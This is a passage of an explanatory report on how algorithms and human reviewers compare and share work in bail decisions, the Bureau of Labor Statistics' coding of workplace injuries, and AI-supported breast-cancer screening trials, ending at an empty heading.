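The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. They are hard to identify from their careers or their override rates. The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges, but no other background characteristic, including experience, political party, race and sex, made a significant difference.

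The stronger judges seem to have made better use of facts that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a note that the defendant might threaten a victim or witness. For defendants with the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, while the stronger judges more often imposed supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

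The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not change detectably.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a written promise. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 hearings from a trial in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in a random selection of cases.

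| Share of hearings | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The recommendations moved decisions slightly towards the tool's but did not change the share that were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not tell how many defendants faced cash bail needlessly, but they could measure the difference between hearings with and without recommendations. Because the selection was random, both groups of hearings contained about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them in that group must have faced cash bail.

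The tool was harder to assess by itself because the trial had no group in which it decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest possible differences between its error rate and the judge's. Within these limits, the tool made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It more often recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge, but this test dates from 2024 and newer models might do better. The peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

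### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably the tool's strictness. In the mid-Atlantic study, the tool could detain only as many people as each judge did. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed its actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. A tool can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still make more mistakes because its cut-off is too low. Some invented figures show how, for 1,000 defendants of whom 150 would commit misconduct if released on a signature:

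| Who decides | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Misconduct after a signature bond | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 250 | 190 | 90 | 280 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 360 | 280 | 70 | 350 |

This tool does better than the judge when it is equally strict. At its own cut-off, it does worse unless misconduct after release is judged more than about 2.7 times as bad as needless cash bail. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), similarly suggests that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing misconduct.

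Other differences between the two places may matter. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool for its own defendants and tested it on them, while the Public Safety Assessment serves many counties. Cash bail also differs from detention, because some defendants pay it. On this evidence, Dane County would do better to make its recommendations more lenient and test them again than to replace the judge with the current ones.

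### Recommendations as cover, and overrides by race

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a 2011 Kentucky policy that added recommendations to the risk predictions judges already had. She compared cases on either side of the high-risk cut-off, before and after the change. For defendants near the cut-off, the recommendations alone made judges 30 to 40 per cent more likely to set no money bail. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation's designers share the blame with the judge if a released defendant commits a crime.

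Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. A court therefore can't assume that judges who agree with the tool more often decide better.

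Through overrides, judges can also treat racial groups unequally even when a tool gives the same advice for each. In slides on her Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Judges may have known relevant facts that the score omitted, so this doesn't prove discrimination in any one case.

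In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have. About a third of the mid-Atlantic judges had smaller racial disparities than the tool when Angelova and colleagues compared defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so restricting the least accurate judges would not necessarily lead to larger disparities.

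Removing race or sex from a tool may not correct a reviewer's own mistaken beliefs. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023), participants estimated other people's maths scores with the help of average scores. When the averages combined men and women, participants wrongly expected women to do worse overall. The gap in their estimates disappeared when they saw separate averages for each sex. These results are preliminary and do not come from a court, but they give some reason to test a tool together with the people who will use it.

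### Which judges to keep, and for which cases

Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis by race, age, education and severity of the charge, and at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool in every group. Dividing defendants into these segments would therefore not have helped the mid-Atlantic city decide where to keep its judges. The differences between judges were larger, with the weaker judges raising the misconduct rate by an average of 3.5 points and the stronger ones lowering it by 1.5.

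These figures produce the overall average of 2.4 points only if the weaker judges handled a little under four-fifths of the cases. If the weaker judges had followed the tool's ranking while the stronger ones kept their discretion, the judges would have lowered misconduct by about 0.3 points overall instead of raising it by 2.4. Almost all of that improvement comes from restricting the weaker judges. Letting the stronger ones keep their discretion adds only the last 0.3 points, and probably less in practice, because some of them may have looked good by luck.

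It is also difficult to tell which judges do better than the tool. The average judge in the study heard about 610 cases and released roughly 500 people. At a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, chance alone could move that judge's result by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and the tool. A judge's results in the first half of the study did help to predict those in the second. That is enough evidence to decide whom to train or whose overrides a colleague should check, but it is weak grounds for taking away one judge's discretion.

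Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering, such as what a defendant can afford. A court could also require judges to record a relevant fact that the tool lacks before they override it. This would still permit the kind of override that the stronger judges made well, though the extra work might discourage some of those overrides too. Neither study tested such a rule.

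### Whether a machine should decide at all

Many people would reject these comparisons because they think a person's liberty should not depend on a machine, however accurate it is. The Intercept (2020) quotes a man whose risk assessment had helped keep him in jail: "I felt like I was being convicted before even being convicted." A risk score reflects how other people with similar records behaved, and a defendant cannot argue with it. People may also want to hold a person, rather than a thing, accountable for mistakes, as Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) note in slides about the Dane County research.

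The usual reply is that human bail decisions often fall short of this ideal too. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan points out that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and the same judge can vary from day to day. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, describes a federal appeals court ruling that the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, violated due process because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

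That reply supports better hearings, but it is a weak argument for letting a machine detain people. The objection to machine decisions applies much less to release, because nobody loses their liberty when a tool orders it. A court could release defendants automatically whenever the tool recommends it, and require a judge to hear the defendant and give reasons before detaining anyone. In the mid-Atlantic city, this would have freed nearly six in ten of the people the judges kept in jail, or about one in ten of all defendants. But Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the court released everyone the tool recommended for release, about 14 per cent of them would commit misconduct.

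## Coding workplace injuries at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics: automation one task at a time

Experts can usually settle how to classify a broken arm, whereas nobody can find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. This let the US Bureau of Labor Statistics score its staff and its software against the same answers when it automated the coding of workplace injuries. It automated one kind of code at a time and gave work back to people when conditions changed.

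### From a written report to six codes

Every year the Bureau's Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses asks employers to describe in their own words how their workers were hurt or fell ill. The Bureau then converts the answers into codes that it can count. In an example from *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017), a nurse was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the nurse suffered a strained lower back trying to catch her.

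| Task | Code for this report |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 29-1141, registered nurse |
| Nature of injury | 1233, strain |
| Part of body | 322, lower back |
| Event | 7143, overexertion in catching |
| Source | 574, patient |
| Secondary source | None |

Until 2014, people assigned all of these codes, for about 300,000 reports a year. Measure (2014), in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, estimates that the first round of coding took 25,000 hours, or about five minutes a report, before anyone looked for errors. Staff chose among some 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for source. In the 2011 survey, the 10,325 cases involving janitors and cleaners included more than 2,000 job titles, and in over 80 per cent of those cases the title contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". Writing rules for so many variations would take a programmer a very long time, so the Bureau trained statistical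 models on reports that its staff had already coded.

### An answer key from three experts

The codes on file were a poor standard for judging the models, because some of them were wrong. When trained coders coded 1,000 reports from scratch, they matched the code on file for only 48 per cent of events and 80 per cent of body parts, though a mismatch could be either coder's mistake.

The 2017 comparison therefore used a reference set, a group of cases for which experts had established the best answers. The Bureau randomly selected 1,000 reports from 2011, hid their existing codes and sent each report to three coding experts in different regions, who could not confer. Experts in the national office then resolved any disagreements.

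Pairs of regional experts agreed only 70.4 per cent of the time on average, so there were many disagreements to resolve. Some reports have no single obvious answer. For instance, an employer may give a worker's job as "firefighter/paramedic", but the official classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. For such reports, the reference answer is partly a ruling by the national office, and a competent expert might have chosen a code that counts as an error.

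Measure compared the Bureau's old manual process with two models. The older model, a logistic regression, weighs individual words and pairs of words. The newer one, a neural network, also takes word order into account.

| Share of codes correct | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
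| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | no model | 85.0% |

The manual process included automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level, but the neural network still made 39 per cent fewer errors on average. It also miscoded three events in ten, which left a lot of room for people to help if the Bureau could tell which reports to give them.

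### How the Bureau chose the threshold

The model gives a probability with each code, and these probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, describes how the Bureau used them to set a confidence threshold. For each possible threshold, it took the model's code when the probability was above the threshold and the human code when it was below. It then scored the mixture against the reference set and looked for the threshold with the best overall quality. Some invented figures for 1,000 reports show how this works:

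| Model's confidence | Reports | Model right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 600 | 570 | 480 |
| 60–90% | 200 | 150 | 140 |
| Below 60% | 200 | 80 | 110 |

In this sample of 1,000 reports, people alone would get 730 right and the model alone 800. If people code only the reports on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold, the total is 820 with a threshold of 90 per cent and 830 with a threshold of 60 per cent. The sample is too small to show reliably which threshold is better, but it does show that people should keep the reports on which the model is least confident.

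The procedure assigns no value to staff time, so the Bureau could justify automation by quality alone and treat the saved hours as a bonus. It also weights all coding errors equally, which is easier to defend for statistics than for decisions about benefits.

### Rare codes

A threshold that gives the best overall quality can still serve rare injuries badly, because common ones dominate the average. Measure therefore also reports a score called macro-F1. For each code, precision is the share of reports given the code that deserved it, and recall is the share of reports deserving the code that received it. The two combine into one figure:

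> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these figures over all codes, so a code that applies to ten reports counts as much as one that applies to ten thousand.

| Macro-F1, out of 100 | Manual process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 46.4 | 56.0 |
| Nature | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| Part of body | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Event | 32.2 | 44.4 |
| Source | 40.7 | 52.4 |
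| Secondary source | 18.2 | 26.2 |

The neural network coded the secondary source correctly 85 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 26.2. Most reports have no secondary source. If 80 per cent had none, a program that always answered "none" would be 80 per cent accurate without identifying any secondary sources.

People did even worse on this measure, so the model's weakness with rare codes does not justify returning all of those codes to staff. People may well be better on particular codes, but the reference set is far too small to show which. It contains 1,000 reports, on average little more than one per occupation code. Even janitors and cleaners, who made up about 3 per cent of cases, would account for only about 34 reports.

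The results also depend on the level of detail. Many users of the statistics work with broader groups, which keep only the first two digits of each code. At that level, the logistic regression did slightly worse than the manual process on event (81.4 against 82.1 per cent) and source (77.1 against 78.7 per cent). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they gave the Bureau less reason to automate those two tasks quickly.

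### Ten years of automation

The Bureau first used its model only to review codes that people had assigned, according to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*. It could thus see where the two disagreed before it relied on the model for anything. From 2014 the model began to assign codes itself, starting with about a quarter of the occupation codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* traces the expansion:

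| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
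| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

Measure's paper and slides disagree about which 2015 figure belongs to nature and which to part of body, but the order of the tasks is the same in either version. A serious fault in the first year could have affected only a quarter of one of the six codes, whereas Michigan's fraud system made complete findings from the start. The large rise in the figures for nature and part of body in 2018 came when the Bureau replaced logistic regression with a neural network.

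The Bureau stopped having people choose most codes, but people may still check the ones assigned automatically. Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024), in *NLP in Practice*, list human review of all the model's predictions among the Bureau's safeguards. These checks probably take less work than the original coding, since repeating it in full would use up most of the time saved. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said that staff now had more time to review coded results and to contact companies whose responses they needed.

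The reference set cannot show whether checkers catch the model's mistakes, because its experts never saw the model's codes. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes a planned experiment on a closely related problem, automation bias in people who see a computer's suggested codes. Each participant would code 24 fictional cases. Some would see suggestions before choosing a code, others would see them only afterwards and could then change their answer, and a control group would see none. The plan was to use online workers because the Bureau could not spare enough of its own coders. Showing the suggestion afterwards preserves the coder's independent judgement, but a person must still code every case by hand.

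### The pandemic and the return of human coders

In the 2020 survey, the share of occupation codes assigned automatically fell from 90 to 65 per cent, and the share of nature codes fell from 94 to 73 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says this happened because staff coded by hand every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona", since such cases were new and very common.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* shows the scale of the change. The classification had no code for COVID-19, so these cases went under "other diseases due to viruses". The Bureau's previous published estimate for that code was 20 cases, for 2015. For 2020 it estimated 390,020 in private industry, a third of all cases in which someone missed at least a day of work.

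This is an extreme example of drift. The model had learned from years in which almost nobody reported a viral disease of this kind. Its probabilities were reliable for reports like the old ones, but it could have assigned a familiar code to a COVID case with high confidence, and the threshold would have let the error through. The Bureau took work away from the model before finding out whether this would happen, so the fall in the table shows how much work it took away, not how many mistakes the model would have made.

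People can follow a new instruction the day they receive it, while a model of this kind must be trained on new examples. Somebody had to read the reports that mentioned COVID, because a simple rule giving every report containing "covid" the viral-disease code would have miscoded a nurse who strained her back while lifting a COVID patient. The keywords were a crude way to choose reports for reading. "Corona" would also select an accident in the Californian city of Corona, though that mistake would waste only a few minutes of staff time. A more serious weakness is that the filter would have missed a report that said only that a worker had "tested positive."

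The return to manual coding was also limited. It covered one segment, COVID cases, which the Bureau could recognise before anyone assigned a code, and the model kept coding other injuries. Staff's decisions on those cases then became training examples, and in 2021 and 2022 the model assigned about 92 per cent of all codes.

In 2021 the Bureau switched to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, although one of its filings dates the change to 2020. Developers first train a transformer on a large body of general text and then adjust it for a particular job, in this case with coded injury reports. Oh illustrates why context matters with two sentences, "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man", which contain the same words but describe different accidents.

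Between 2019 and 2021 the automatic share rose from 71 to 94 per cent for source and from 73 to 95 per cent for event. The new model probably caused much of the increase, but the survey had also begun to collect details of injuries that led only to restricted duties or a job transfer, which changed the mix of reports. A higher automatic share does not prove higher accuracy, which the Bureau checks separately by testing each model on reference cases before using it.

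### New codes for old injuries

Automation fell again in 2023, this time because the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification. The share of nature codes assigned automatically dropped from 95 to 72 per cent. The share for occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification that did not change that year, rose from 83 to 89 per cent.

The Bureau's usual teaching example is a janitor who slips on a wet gym floor and fractures an arm. In Measure's slides from 2019, the fracture is code 111 and the fall is code 422. In Oh's slides from 2024, they are 124 and 4312. Accidents of this kind had not changed, but the codes in the old training data were now outdated, and the Bureau had to convert them.

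Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might require a return to manual coding until there were enough new examples. In its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to reduced training data and expects automation to recover over the following years. An organisation that has dismissed all its coders would have no one to do the manual coding during such a period, so any estimate of what automation saves should include the cost of keeping some of them.

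### An audit sample after automation

An audit sample is for detecting changes that nobody announces, such as a new machine that causes unfamiliar injuries or employers who start filling in the form differently. The Bureau did not need one to discover COVID-19 or its own new codes. Measure recommends holding back some cases and continually reassessing the model, but does not specify a design. The error rates for nature of injury, about 20 per cent for the manual process and about 9 per cent for the neural network, can be used to work one out.

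Suppose the Bureau draws a random sample of 400 reports a month and has three experts code each one without seeing the model's answer. If the model is still wrong 9 per cent of the time, the error rate measured in each sample will normally fall between about 6 and 12 per cent. At five minutes per coding, this takes 100 hours a month, plus the time to settle disagreements. Over a year, that is about 5 per cent of the 25,000 hours that the first round of manual coding used to take.

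The Bureau should stratify the sample by industry. Health care and social assistance accounted for about three-quarters of the COVID cases in 2020, so a separate sample from that industry would most likely have shown the problem first. The Bureau could take 100 reports a month from each of four industry groups. If a new disease made up 5 per cent of the health-care reports, that month's sample would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one case. If it made up only 1 per cent, the chance would be 63 per cent.

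The Bureau should also decide in advance what result would bring the human coders back. The model should be compared with the people who would take over, so it could keep a group of industries only while the Bureau could be 95 per cent confident, based on the sample, that the model's error rate was below the human coders' 20 per cent. In a sample of 100 reports, this means 13 errors or fewer. With 14 or more, staff would code that group until the model passed again. A model whose error rate had risen to 30 per cent would pass less than once in a thousand times.

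A model that was still wrong 9 per cent of the time would fail a check by chance about 6 per cent of the time. With four groups checked monthly, that makes about three false alarms a year. Each one takes staff time and probably reduces accuracy, since people make more mistakes than the model on ordinary reports. The Bureau could reduce false alarms by drawing a second sample before acting on a narrow failure.

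Having people code a sample of reports without the model's help is also a way to find mistakes that the checkers miss. As the model assigns more codes, more of its future training data consists of its own earlier answers, so the next model may learn a missed mistake as correct.

### Why the Bureau could afford to experiment

The Bureau uses the survey's codes to estimate how many injuries of each kind occur. The codes don't affect any worker's benefits, and the federal safety regulator decides where to send inspectors using separate data it collects from individual workplaces. The Bureau can therefore tolerate a 30 per cent error rate in its event codes, which would be indefensible in a system that accused people of fraud.

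Mistakes are also easy to undo. The written report still exists after the model codes it, so staff can recode it. The Bureau also publishes its results long after the injuries happen; the figures for 2020 came out in November 2021. A code has no effect on anyone before publication, so even a check made months later can be prior review.

These advantages are greatest for scattered errors, which partly cancel out in a national total, unlike consistent errors. If a model always recorded a rare chemical burn as an ordinary one, the hazard would disappear from the statistics, and safety officials would have no reason to look for it.

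## Breast-cancer screening: replacing the second reader for low-risk scans

A tumour that a radiologist misses keeps growing, so screening errors are more urgent than wrong injury codes, which can wait months for correction. The evidence on removing a reviewer is also unusually strong for breast screening, because Swedish researchers tested the change in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

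### What the second reader adds

Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every one to three years. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. Difficult cases go to a meeting where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The second reader finds few additional cancers. Double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women, in a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Britain also has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

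Women with a clear result have no further tests, so nobody can tell on the day of the screening which cancers both readers missed. Some of those cancers appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

The interval cancer rate only partly reflects mistakes, since some tumours become visible only after the scan. When researchers re-examined earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancer cases.

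### How the Swedish trial divided the scans

The MASAI trial ran at four screening sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. 0.2 per cent of women opted out.

Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists saw the score before they began. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could switch on marks showing suspicious areas after reading the images without them.

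Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early. They hoped it would make them less likely to recall healthy women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones, which would be a useful form of automation bias. The radiologists were told to recall the 1 per cent of women with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 39 per cent of that group.

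MASAI therefore both removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader help. A hospital that only removes the second reader cannot rely on the trial's results. Double reading in Malmö was also a weaker check than it could have been, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. Where the two work independently, as in Germany, removing the second may do more harm.

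### What a 20 per cent margin allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. To pass, it had to show with 95 per cent confidence that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was less than 20 per cent higher than with double reading. Lång and colleagues chose this margin by weighing the additional cancers against the work saved.

How much harm to accept in exchange for less work is a value judgement. With double reading, 176 out of every 100,000 women in the trial had an interval cancer, one that surfaces before the next screening, so the 20 per cent margin allows about 35 more. Suppose that radiologists could have seen a quarter of the 176, or 44, at screening. Randomisation makes invisible tumours about equally common in both groups, so nearly all of the 35 extra cancers would be visible ones that the reader overlooked. The margin would therefore allow the number of overlooked cancers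 to rise from 44 to 79, or by about 80 per cent.

The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if the software group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts of readings and false alarms come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

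| Measure | With the software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that radiologists found at screening, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall. The software group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, so this saves about 970 hours of a radiologist's time.

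The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed its non-inferiority test, but it would have failed with a margin of 15 per cent. Because the interval includes 1, the trial does not establish a reduction, although a press release reprinted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant.

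### Age, breast density and type of cancer

Sensitivity was higher with the software across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense tissue can hide tumours, so higher sensitivity would be especially useful there. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1 per cent with the software and 60 per cent without it. Chance can easily distort such figures. If each arm had 40 of these cancers, for example, the margin of error on the 11-point difference would be about 20 points.

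Results differed by type of cancer. For invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding breast tissue, the published counts give a sensitivity of 78 per cent with the software and 71 per cent without. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity for in situ cancers, which have not spread, was 90.7 per cent with the software and 91.8 per cent without. Only 11 women in the trial had an in situ interval cancer, so this comparison is very weak evidence. Radiologists also found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with the software than without it (31 against 40), but this difference may also be due to chance. A hospital cannot use the type of cancer to decide who needs a second reader, because it learns the type only after a biopsy.

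The trial was too small to establish non-inferiority within each group. Even if the ratio were exactly 0.88 in every part of the population, the upper confidence limit in each half of the participants would be about 1.34, above the permitted 1.2. In a group with a tenth of the interval cancers, it would be about 2.25, so the trial could not rule out that the software had more than doubled the rate there. At a ratio of 0.88, a group needs about 160 interval cancers to show non-inferiority, and the entire trial had 175.

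Consistent results across age groups still make a large failure in any one group less likely, particularly when the software has no obvious reason to fail there. But a health service that wanted the same standard of proof for women over 70, who were about 11 per cent of participants, would need a trial several times as large or combined data from several trials.

Researchers can partly check this at lower cost by running the software on old mammograms from women who were later found to have cancer and comparing its scores across groups. If it gave a score of 10 to 90% of cancers in one group but only 60% in another, scans from the lower-scoring group should still get a second reader. Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same software on the control group's scans and reviewing the interval cancers to see which were already visible.

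### Groups that nobody counted

Swedish clinics do not routinely record race or ethnicity, for privacy reasons, so MASAI has no results by ethnic group. According to Hernström and colleagues, up to 35 per cent of women in the trial's target population have an immigrant background.

A good overall result could hide a serious failure in one group of women. Suppose that a group makes up a tenth of women and would normally have a tenth of the interval cancers. If the software raised that group's rate by 60 per cent and lowered everyone else's by 20 per cent, the overall ratio would be 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.88, the same figure the trial reported.

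Nothing suggests that this happened. Transpara's developers trained it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which makes a gap of that size less likely, but the results still need to be measured. Researchers might be able to do this without clinics recording anyone's ethnicity, by linking the trial data to official statistics on immigrant background and publishing only group totals.

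Other limits apply to everyone. One unit in Malmö read all the scans, which came from one make of X-ray machine. Most of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and future readers may have less practice at working without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using AI routinely. That was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

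Software updates can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version of the system gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for an older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader, so a hospital should test each version before relying on it.

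### Germany: two readers and an alarm

Germany's PRAIM study covered more women in more places. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use an AI system called Vara, so the study did not test removing a reader.

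Vara labels the least suspicious scans "normal". It also has a "safety net", which alerts the radiologist only after they clear a scan that the software rates as highly suspicious, and shows where the suspected tumour is. This protects the radiologist's first judgement better than showing a score at the start. Among 260,739 women in the software group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

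After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent. The recall rate was about the same. The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the software for scans labelled normal and switched to another program for the rest. In the raw figures, the software group's detection rate was only 8 per cent higher, and its recall rate was 16 per cent higher. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results when they tested their adjustment in several ways, but random assignment, as in MASAI, would have avoided the problem.

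PRAIM provides more evidence about individual groups than MASAI does, at least for detection. The test was whether the detection rate with the software was at most 10 per cent lower than without it, and the software passed in both age bands, for dense and non-dense breasts, and for first and later screenings. It failed the recall test among women in their sixties, whose recall rate could have been as much as 11.9 per cent higher, above the permitted 10 per cent. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that the software suits all women in the programme, but they do not yet have interval cancer rates for any group.

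### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman with one of these goes through surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. It does not show up in accuracy figures, because a pathologist confirms that the cancer is real and the trial's researchers count the detection as a success.

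Some of the extra cancers found with the software in MASAI may have been overdiagnosed. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with the software than with double reading, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. The software group therefore had 65 more known cancers, although the two groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size. Some of the difference may be chance, some may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, and the rest could be overdiagnosis. Even if all 65 were harmless, excluding them would leave sensitivity with the software at about 77 per cent, above the 73.8 per cent for double reading.

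Researchers disagree about how to interpret the extra cases. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* sees them as a sign of real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues add that each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. Radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with the software and 6 without it.

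However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers in MASAI were grade I, the slowest-growing grade. In PRAIM, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the increase in detected cancers. Eisemann and colleagues treat overdiagnosis as an open question, and Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

The next round of screening, which Lång's team plans to study, should help show whether the software mostly finds dangerous cancers early. If it does, fewer of them should turn up in the same women in that round. The answer matters more for how hospitals use the software's marks and alerts than for whether they keep the second reader, since a hospital could make the software flag fewer findings without changing how many people read each scan.

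### When nobody reads the scan

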